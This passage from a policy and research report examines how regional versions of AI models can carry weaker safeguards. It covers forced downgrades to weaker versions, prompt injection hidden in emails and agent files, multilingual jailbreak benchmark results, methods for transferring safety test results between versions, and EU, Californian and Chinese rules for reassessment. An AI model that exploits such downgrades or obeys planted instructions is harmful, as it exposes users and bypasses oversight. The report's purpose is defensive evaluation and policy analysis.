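Resellers could cause the same problem without anyone trying to evade a rule. If a developer chooses safeguards by the country a request comes from, and a reseller forwards all its customers' requests from one country, every customer gets that country's safeguards. In Pal's test of jailbreaks from different cities, an intermediary may have hidden users' locations this way.

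Automatic fallbacks most resemble FREAK because they could expose an honest user. Suppose a company in Canada uses an AI assistant to read its email, and the hosting platform sends some requests to a weaker regional version when its main servers are busy, without the company's knowledge. An attacker who hides instructions in an email might succeed only because the weaker version read it.

Even an occasional fallback can matter. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on the lead version and 40% on the regional one, and 5% of requests go to the regional version, the overall success rate is

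0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

The regional version would handle one in twenty requests but account for about two thirds of the successful attacks. An attacker who could trigger the fallback at will, perhaps by flooding the main servers, would succeed 40% of the time.

An attacker might be able to force someone else's request onto a weaker regional version of an AI model. This risk is inferred from how such services work, and no case has been documented. Amazon's Bedrock has offered global routes to some models, and Vercel lets developers choose substitutes for Fable 5, but neither feature is evidence that regional rules send requests to versions with weaker safeguards.

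### Where the comparison with encryption fails

In FREAK, the attacker needed control over a victim's network traffic to force a downgrade. People who want harmful help from an AI model can choose the weakest version they can reach without that control, which makes a weak AI version easier to misuse than export encryption. But they can also download an open-weight model and run it without a safeguard classifier, so a weak regional version adds much danger only if it is more capable or more convenient than what they can already get.

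The damage also differs, because someone who breaks an encryption key can read everything encrypted with it, while weaker safeguards in an AI model only make each attack more likely to work. The harm from a successful attack depends on what the model can do.

An AI developer that hosts all its models can remove a weak version more easily than weak encryption could be removed in 2015, when the many owners of millions of servers and browsers each had to install a fix. The developer can withdraw the version itself and has no technical need to keep it for old equipment, though customers who have built products around it may object.

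Adrian and colleagues note that servers could have prevented Logjam by including the name of the encryption mode in the signed message, because the browser would then have noticed the change. An AI service could similarly attach a developer-signed label to each answer that identifies the version and safeguards used to produce it. The Canadian company's software could then reject answers from the weaker version.

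A label would not protect the woman in London, because the person making the image wants the weaker setting. X could protect her better by applying the strictest rule everywhere, but that would also block images that are legal where the user lives.

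## Whether a safety test of one version holds for another

A signed label would let a customer reject answers from a version that nobody has tested. Most regional versions are less clear-cut, because the developer has tested a lead version that resembles them. Testing every version from scratch is expensive, so developers and regulators need to know which of the lead version's results they can reuse.

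### What a test result covers

A safety test measures one configuration, with one set of prompts, in one language, using one way of judging answers. Changing any of these can change the result.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including the rules for when it searches for information, calls a larger model or passes a request to a person. They point out that a system low on computing power may shorten the text it gives the model or switch off a checking step. Two regions using the same weights and official settings could therefore get different protection at busy times.

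The choice of test prompts can reverse the result of a safety comparison between two versions of a model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after fine-tuning on school maths problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on one standard set of harmful requests, but more often on another set.

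The result of a safety test depends just as much on which classifier judges the answers. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) used three safeguard classifiers to check the same 49,620 answers from Karnak, an Arabic language model. The attack success rate was 19.8% according to one classifier, 8.8% according to another and 0.8% according to the third. Karnak was also the safest of three Arabic models according to the third classifier, but the least safe according to the other two.

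### A limit on how much worse the regional version can be

Suppose the lead version gives harmful answers to a share *h* of the test prompts. On a share *d* of the same prompts, one version gives a harmful answer and the other doesn't. The regional version can give a harmful answer where the lead version also did, which accounts for at most *h* of the prompts, or where the lead version did not, which accounts for at most *d*. Its harmful rate therefore satisfies

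*h*<sub>regional</sub> ≤ *h* + *d*.

The regional rate reaches this limit only if every difference makes the regional version worse. The exact rate is *h* + *d*<sub>worse</sub> − *d*<sub>better</sub>, where *d*<sub>worse</sub> is the share of prompts on which only the regional version is harmful and *d*<sub>better</sub> is the share on which only the lead version is harmful.

For example, suppose testers send the lead version 300 prompts and get no harmful answers. If its true rate of harmful answers is *h*, the chance of this result is (1 − *h*)^300, which falls below 5% once *h* exceeds about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that *h* is below about 1%. If the two versions differ on 2% of prompts, the regional version's rate is at most about 3%.

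The 2% is also an estimate. If it comes from six differences in a separate sample of 300 similar prompts, the true share could be nearly 4%, which raises the total limit to about 5%. Each of the two upper limits in that total has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the testers can be only 90% confident in the total.

This limit is useful when the original test was expensive, perhaps because weapons experts graded every answer, and comparing the two versions is cheaper than grading again. If people have already graded both versions' answers to the same prompts, they can count the regional version's harmful answers directly. The limit holds even if the comparison flags many harmless differences, as long as it catches every change from harmless to harmful. For example, if both versions give identical answers to 98% of prompts, they can't differ in harmfulness on more than 2%. Models usually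 choose their words partly at random, so testers would have to turn that randomness off or compare meanings.

Abbas and colleagues propose a statistic for the drift between successive versions of a system, *t* and *t* + 1:

*D*<sub>*t*,*t*+1</sub> = Pr<sub>*x*∼𝒟</sub>[*g*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*x*)].

Here *x* is a request drawn from 𝒟, the mix of requests the system receives, and *g*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *D* is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome. The same formula applies to a lead version and a regional one.

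*D* can replace *d* only if the outcomes are "harmful" and "not harmful". Abbas and colleagues warn that their statistic misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions answer a question about medicine doses, one correctly and the other dangerously, *D* records no difference.

### Attackers who choose their prompts

The limit describes an average over a fixed mix of prompts, but attackers look for the prompts that work. If two versions differ on 2% of the test prompts, an attacker who sends only prompts from that 2% may succeed every time. *d* is 100% for that attacker's mix, so the limit is useless.

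An attacker may not need long to find a prompt that works on the regional version. If 2% of the attacker's ideas work, 100 independent ideas have about an 87% chance of including at least one that does. The attacker can then reuse or publish that prompt.

Testers have to search for attacks on the regional version itself, not just replay those that worked on the lead version. Mitra found that attacks replayed from one Gemma generation on another missed most of what a fresh search discovered.

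### The same prompts in ten languages

Government testing bodies from Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere belong to an international network that tests AI models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three joint exercises the network has published. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which testers produced more than 6,000 new translations of English prompts. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human annotators then judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided helping with harm.

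On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the results for every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Both models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

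An English test can miss failures in other languages even when the average differences between languages are small. Canadian testers compared 496 Farsi answers with their English equivalents. In 21 cases only the Farsi answer was unacceptable, and in six cases both were. An English test would have caught only six of the 27 unacceptable Farsi answers. In one of the 21 cases, the model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps for sharing such information.

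The Canadian testers found no such gap for Cantonese. A model was as likely to fail in English and pass in Cantonese as the reverse. Results still sometimes differed between the two languages, but failures in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. In the terms used above, *d*<sub>worse</sub> and *d*<sub>better</sub> were about equal, but *d* was not zero.

The Cantonese result is also limited. The testers translated only 148 prompts, about privacy and intellectual property, and none were jailbreaks. One model replied entirely in English to half of them and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%, so for that model the test often compared two English answers.

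Local law made some prompts invalid. The testers wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there was harmless. Where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, giving the same help could still be a failure.

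A model can also pass a safety test because it misinterprets the prompt. One French jailbreak hid a forbidden question about the moon landing in a simple code. The model decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, so the testers had to mark the reply as acceptable. A more capable regional version might decode the question correctly and answer it.

Vij and colleagues also compared the human ratings with an AI judge's. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Such a judge can't reliably detect a difference of 2% between two versions. The human ratings have limits too, since most languages had few annotators and the main results come from a single run.

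The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 tasks about fraud and 79 about leaks of sensitive information. The testers translated the tasks into eight languages, along with parts of the tools, because an agent in Korea would often read Korean files and messages. In some tasks, a file contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the user's legitimate task, so a regional version could not pass by refusing everything.

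### Crimes and customs that translation misses

Translated test prompts rarely cover harms that exist in only one country. In South Korea, for example, many tenants pay their landlord a large deposit under a system called *jeonse*, and fraudsters forge property records to steal it. A test written in English is unlikely to include a request for help forging those records.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for ten countries, each in one local language. Each test has 450 jailbreak prompts and 100 scenarios about cultural sensitivities, or 5,500 items in all. AI models drafted the material, and two native speakers per country ranked the requests and scenarios and chose which to keep. The table shows the attack success rates for some of the ten leading models tested.

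| Model | United States | Türkiye | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Average of all ten | 34.5% | 39.1% | 52.8% | 57.0% |

A developer that tested Grok only on the American prompts would have badly underestimated its weaknesses abroad, because the prompts for each of the other nine countries succeeded against it at least 21% of the time. But GPT-5.4 resisted the Turkish prompts better than the American ones, and Llama 4 did much better on those for the UAE. The choice of model also often mattered more than the country. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was safer in the UAE, its worst country, than GPT-5.4 was in the United States.

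Each country has its own prompts, so part of the gap may exist because some sets are harder than others. The researchers also can't separate the effects of country and language, because they tested only one language in each country. They kept only attacks that had fooled at least one of three other models, so the rates are probably much higher than for ordinary harmful requests. The AI judge agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of a sample of jailbreak answers.

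Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Some refused properly, but others had low attack success rates because they gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. CroissantLLM, a French and English model, had a rate of 8.0% but scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a local replacement model has good safeguards, unless testers also check that it understands the requests.

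The cultural scenarios test a different kind of mistake, such as suggesting chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where people associate them with death. The ten leading models identified the problem 83.2% of the time when a short question focused on the sensitive detail, but only 49.9% of the time when the detail was a minor part of a larger task. In the larger tasks, the rate was 69.5% for the United States and 37.7% for India. Most of these mistakes are less serious than helping a fraudster, but the scenarios also cover local laws that users could break without realising it.

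### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages, and the models produced 60,000 answers in total. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The labels matched across all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

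That figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. A harmless explanation in Hindi and a refusal in Tamil count as a disagreement, even though neither helps anyone do harm. All 12 labels also have to match. If each translation had an independent 84.3% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12.8% of the time (0.843^12). The figure therefore doesn't show that *d* is 87% for any given pair of languages. On another measure of consistency across languages, the models ranged from 58.0% for a small Mistral model to 84.8% for Grok-3.

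A single model's share of safe answers often varied considerably by language. Models refused more often and gave more ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. The small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Some of the ambiguity may come from the experiment. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited answers to 200 tokens, and models often need more tokens to write the same sentence in an Indian script than in English. The limit could therefore have cut off long answers too early for the judge to classify them properly. GPT-4o's labels also agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels.

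### Standard Arabic and regional dialects

Formal written Arabic is much the same across the Arab world, but spoken dialects differ a great deal, and people often type in them in everyday messages. A developer that tests a model only in the standard language may miss how it behaves with most users. Abdelnasser and colleagues collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and produced versions of each in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. The table shows attack success rates averaged over 11 types of harm, weighted equally.

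| Model | Standard Arabic | Five dialects | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% on average | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% on average | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% on average | +3.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4–5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

ALLaM was slightly safer in dialect, but the difference could be due to chance. The other three models were probably less safe in dialect, though the differences were fairly small. Qwen was still safer in dialect than Fanar or Karnak were in standard Arabic.

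Much larger changes appear within particular types of harm. Qwen's failure rate for intellectual property requests rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. Few prompts belong to that category, so Qwen's failure rate over all 8,270 prompts rose only from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%. ALLaM's average was stable even though it became worse at refusing intellectual property requests and better at refusing requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

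Every dialect prompt has a standard Arabic equivalent, so these results can be used to check the *h* + *d* limit. For Fanar, 34 intellectual property prompts drew a harmful answer only in Saudi Arabic, and 14 only in standard Arabic. The difference of 20 equals 12.0 percentage points, so the category must contain about 166 prompts. The outcomes therefore differed on 48 of 166, or 29%. Adding this to the standard Arabic rate of 30.1% gives a limit of 59%. The actual Saudi rate was 42.2%, well below the limit, because on 14 of the 48 prompts the Saudi version was the one that did not draw a harmful answer.

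Translation may account for some of the change. An AI model wrote the dialect prompts, and native speakers checked only a sample of 120, all Egyptian. The models also replied in standard Arabic about 98% of the time, so the experiment hardly tested whether classifiers can recognise harmful answers in dialect.

Abdelnasser and colleagues asked people to label 1,440 answers and compared the three classifiers' results with those labels. The best classifier, Qwen3Guard, caught 89.0% of the harmful answers, and the worst, PolyGuard, caught 6.7%. PolyGuard still classified 59.0% of all answers correctly because most were safe. A program that called every answer safe would have scored 57.6%.

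A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the judge misses harmful answers. If a judge flags none of 300 answers, the rate of flagged answers is probably below 1%. But if the judge catches only 6.7% of harmful answers, the true harmful rate could still be as high as almost 15% (1%/0.067). With a judge that catches 89%, that upper limit would be only slightly above 1%.

### What carries over and what testers must repeat

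| Result for the lead version | Does it apply to the regional version? |
|---|---|
| Upper limit on a dangerous ability | Usually, if the weights are the same and there are no additional tools |
| A jailbreak that works | Possibly; testers should try it on the regional version |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Not after fine-tuning, and not in an untested language |
| Performance of a filter | Only for the same filter, languages and kinds of request |
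| Answers about local crimes, laws and customs | No |
| Willingness to answer harmless questions | Not after fine-tuning, a change of filter or a change of language |

An upper limit on ability carries over best to another version because it depends mainly on the weights. Suppose experts give a model good tools, test it without refusals or filters, and still find that it can't guide someone through making a dangerous virus. Adding a filter or a system prompt in another country won't give the same weights that ability. Asking in another language is also unlikely to help, since models usually know less, or express what they know less well, outside English. Vij and colleagues cite research that found a performance gap of about 20% between Cantonese and English.

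The limit holds only if the experts got the most out of the model. A test in which the model refused to help measures its willingness and gives little evidence of its ability. The limit can also fail if the regional version has a search tool or database that the experts didn't use, or if local fine-tuning added relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning on a large collection of biology papers might add such knowledge, though a school syllabus probably wouldn't. If the company has replaced the model with another developer's, the original limit doesn't apply.

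Refusals are much less dependable. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for particular tasks often raised attack success rates across five model families, which agrees with Seth and colleagues' results for SafeTune. Even with unchanged weights, a different system prompt or language can change what a model refuses. The law may use a different standard to decide when two versions are similar enough to share an assessment, but versions that meet it could still refuse different requests.

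### A minimum test for a regional version

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set of old prompts and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. A modest test of a regional version could do the same in six steps:

1. *Use the real product.* Testers record the model, system prompt, filters and tools, then send requests through the same app or service as local users.
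2. *Repeat 300 harmful requests from the lead version's tests.* These should include jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed. Testers send them in the original language and in each main local language or dialect, and inspect every request on which only the regional version fails.
3. *Add 300 new local requests.* Native speakers write them from local scams, laws and social conflicts, and leave out any that are harmless under local law.
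4. *Add 100 harmless requests.* Some should sound dangerous, such as a question about medicine doses. Refusals and irrelevant replies count as failures.
5. *Search for new attacks.* Skilled testers spend several days trying to jailbreak the regional version and change their methods as they learn. If it can use tools, they also hide instructions in local-language files and messages.
6. *Check the judge.* People grade a sample of the answers, including many that the AI judge called safe, to estimate how much it misses.

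The three sets contain 700 requests for each language. Running each request three times would show how much the answers vary. Grading the resulting 2,100 answers at two minutes each would take one person 70 hours, so even a small country could grade all of them by hand for one or two languages. However, three clean runs of the same 300 requests provide much less evidence than one clean run of 900 different ones.

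Testers should report separate totals for each language and type of harm, because an average could hide a problem like Qwen's with intellectual property. With only 30 requests of one type, though, even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, so testers who are worried about a particular harm should write more requests about it.

Local testers also need enough access to run the test themselves. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading the joint exercises also ran the models. In the exercise on agents, Kenya wrote fraud tasks, translated and graded material, and contributed to the analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model. If local testers can only write prompts and grade answers, they depend on someone else to repeat the test after an update.

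This minimum test would miss rare failures. A clean result on 300 requests still allows a failure rate of about 1%, so a version that receives 1,000 similar requests a day could give ten harmful answers. The test would also miss most problems that develop over long conversations, and attacks that take weeks to find. The sample might not include the words that trigger a hidden weakness, as mentions of Tibet seemed to do when DeepSeek wrote code. Testers working at a quiet hour might never reach the weaker model or reduced checks that the service uses when it is busy.

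The result also applies only until the developer changes something. If the developer retrains a filter every week, testers would have to repeat at least the 300 old requests each time, and the local and harmless requests whenever the change could affect the responses to them.

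## When the law requires a changed version to be assessed again

Developers can change a model every week, and no regulator could review every change, so the EU, California and China each need a way to decide which changes matter. The EU's rules depend mainly on whether a change has made a model riskier. California lets large developers write their own definition of a substantial change. China's rules depend on whether the details a company has filed with the government are still correct and whether an update is important. None of these rules refers specifically to regional versions.

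### When the EU treats a changed model as new

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic calculations.

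These duties began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office offered to help companies comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines, though it may not have fined anyone yet. Providers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers therefore have the most time to bring some of the oldest models into compliance, such as the Llama 3 text models that EU companies may still be using.

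A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator, so a modifier normally becomes a provider only if the modification took more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

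Very few local versions would come close to the threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A ministry that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would use 1/50,000 of that amount.

Even when a modification exceeds the threshold, the new provider only has to document its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

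The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by that provider, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, never creates a new model. The preliminary guidelines were stricter and would have counted a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it took more than about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

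The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. This sensibly limits paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. In Seth and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary code removed most of a small model's refusals while using little computing power. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

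The original provider usually keeps its duties when another company builds its model into a product for the EU. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the exception is a provider that explicitly excludes the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 might count as such an exclusion, but the case is difficult because the licence lets Europeans use finished products that contain the model.

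### The Code of Practice on updates and similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the more detailed rules on changed models, and its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The safety chapter's drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

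Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess its risks and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting them. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use, including how their safeguards and risks differ. This requirement is the closest that any of the three systems comes to a duty to disclose a regional version. However, it is unclear whether it covers a version that the developer offers only outside the EU.

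A signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For other causes, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of its internal approval.

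Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. An old regional version may not be among the most capable models, so its report can miss these updates. Its filters may be going out of date, as in Piet and colleagues' experiment.

A shorter route exists for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. A second model qualifies, separately for each type of risk, if it meets three conditions:

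1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm.
2. On quick benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

If a model qualifies, its developer can skip independent outside testing and the six-monthly updates. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the report or give outside researchers free access.

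A national fine-tune would often meet the second condition, because local training rarely adds dangerous abilities. The third condition should catch weaker refusals, but it refers to known differences, and a developer that hasn't repeated its refusal tests may not know of any. The AI Office could reply that the published research makes weaker refusals foreseeable. If the Office accepted benchmark scores alone, a version that refused far fewer dangerous requests could pass as similarly safe.

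A reference model can also lose its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious jailbreak. For any version that relied on it, the developer then has six months to find another reference or do the assessment work it skipped for that version. The developer must still keep the version's risks acceptable in the meantime.

### How companies document models in one family

Public training-data summaries give some evidence of how companies decide which models belong together. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). These figures don't give the share of models without a summary, because one summary can cover several models.

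Google published one document for a whole family, such as Gemini Pro, even where the group saw significant differences between the models and their training. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important technical and legal differences, such as when each model reached the market. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

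OpenAI may not have broken any rule. If Sol is a further development of Luna, the two could count as one model, and one summary would be enough. The group plans to treat such cases as separate models in future, so its count of missing summaries depends partly on a legal interpretation that the Commission may not share.

If a company covers a whole family of models, including regional versions, in one summary, readers may not be able to tell that one version had extra training on a government's material. Even a separate summary would describe only the training data, not whether the version still refused dangerous requests. The group rated most of the summaries it assessed C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and found many very hard to locate.

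### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes any fine-tuning by the developer, so a model just below the threshold can cross it through further training.

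A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders were involved in them. A developer doesn't need the state's permission to release the model.

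The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a new report. One company could require a new report whenever refusals drop by more than five percentage points, and another only when the model gains dangerous abilities. If a company breaks its own rule, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

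The law's definition of releasing a model isn't limited to customers in California. Read literally, it could require a Californian company to publish a report on a version it offers only in Estonia or the UAE, though it's uncertain whether a court would read it that way. The law seems not to cover a foreign ministry that fine-tunes the model itself, because the law's main duties fall on whoever did the large-scale training.

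Californian lawmakers chose this approach deliberately. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as light-touch and based on transparency. The bill requires large developers to explain what they do but sets no particular safety standards. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after strong objections from industry.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and agrees that developers should update their published safety documents when they substantially modify a model. It opposes rules that fix particular technical methods, because those may soon be out of date. It also wants one federal standard, since state laws differ. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with laws of this kind. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois requires outside evaluations,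 which California leaves optional. The Trump administration also objects to state laws it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### China's filing rules

China regulates the service a company offers to the public more than the model behind it. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes public chatbots.

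The measures also require providers to amend their filings. An earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, to which the measures refer, gives a company ten working days to do this after its filed details change. Those details include the form of the service, the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it.

Neither text specifies which model updates count as a change. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee adds that providers should organise another security assessment themselves after an important update, but it doesn't define "important". A replacement model or a major round of fine-tuning therefore probably needs a new assessment, and possibly a new filing. A small adjustment to a filter probably needs neither. Extending a service to new devices may also require another registration, since Apple registered again to extend its Chinese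 AI features from phones to tablets.

The Chinese government wants control over services that can influence public opinion. Officials with that priority could miss an update that weakens a model's refusals on other topics.

### One fine-tune and one new classifier

Suppose a large Californian company has a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has signed the EU's Code and already submitted the Model Report to the AI Office. The company fine-tunes the model for Portugal. A month later, after a researcher reports a jailbreak, it tightens the Portuguese version's safeguard classifier. The table shows the company's duties under EU and Californian law, and what Chinese law would probably require if the version were instead for a service offered to the public in China.

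| Event | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases the fine-tuned version | New assessment before release if the training materially undermined the safety justification, then an updated report to the AI Office; otherwise, a description in the next report update | Public transparency report by the release date, if the company's framework counts the change as substantial | Security assessment and filing with the internet regulator for a new service; an amended filing within ten working days if an existing service's details change |
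| The company tightens the classifier | No assessment in advance if the change only lowers the risk; an updated report to the AI Office within a reasonable time if the jailbreak undermined the justification | Probably nothing, unless the company's framework counts the change as substantial | An amended filing if the filed details change; another self-assessment if the update is important |
| One person dies because of a jailbroken answer | Report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within 10 days | Usually nothing | Report to the authorities if the answer was illegal content |

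Fine-tuning is the more important change in all three systems, consistent with evidence that it can weaken refusals. If Portugal's education ministry did the same training itself, it would almost certainly stay below the EU's one-third threshold, so it would not become the provider of a new model. Its chatbot could still fall under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. Users would face the same risk whoever did the training, but the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

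If the company loosened the classifier because Portuguese teachers complained about false alarms, the change could materially undermine its safety justification for the model. If it did, the Code would require a new assessment before release. Under SB 53, whether the company needed a new assessment would again depend mostly on its own framework.

As the last row shows, California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Harm from misuse counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to another California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would rarely qualify. Developers must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within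 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

### Whether the rules can delay an urgent fix

California's law is unlikely to delay a fix, since a developer can publish the report when releasing it. China's ten working days and new self-assessment also start after the change. Under these rules, a company can repair its model first and do the paperwork later. The 2023 measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the problem through further training or other means, and report it. A cautious company might still consult the regulator before changing a registered model, which could delay the fix even though the rules don't require it to wait.

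The EU's Code is the most likely of the three to cause a delay, though only for some fixes. A new classifier that only blocks more attacks doesn't undermine the safety justification, so the company can install it at once. Retraining the weights can have side effects, and if these could be material, the company must finish its assessment before releasing the new weights. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of the tests involved.

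In the earlier example of fix lag, the lead version gave 20 harmful answers a day until the developer repaired it, so four more weeks of delay would add 560. A company could avoid most of those answers by installing a temporary classifier while it tests the new weights. It could also reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies, which the Code allows.

The Code also lets a company deliver its report up to 15 business days late if the company submits an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The extension covers only the report, not the assessment, so it saves little time when testing is the slow part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's risk management far more demanding than current industry practice. Some delay before a major retraining may be worthwhile, because a rushed change to the weights can remove one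 weakness but introduce another.

The Code also requires signatories to give qualified outside researchers access to their most capable models, and signatories normally can't block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, about six weeks. If a developer takes 74 days to repair a local version, as in the same example, attackers could have about a month to use the published technique on it. The developer can ask for a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

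### Fixes made in another country

None of the three systems explicitly requires a developer that fixes a model in one country to fix its versions everywhere else. The EU's Code comes closest, because it requires a signatory to keep the risks of its models acceptable and to take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models, without limiting these to events in Europe. A company that fixed a dangerous jailbreak in the United States but left the same weakness in its Portuguese version would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

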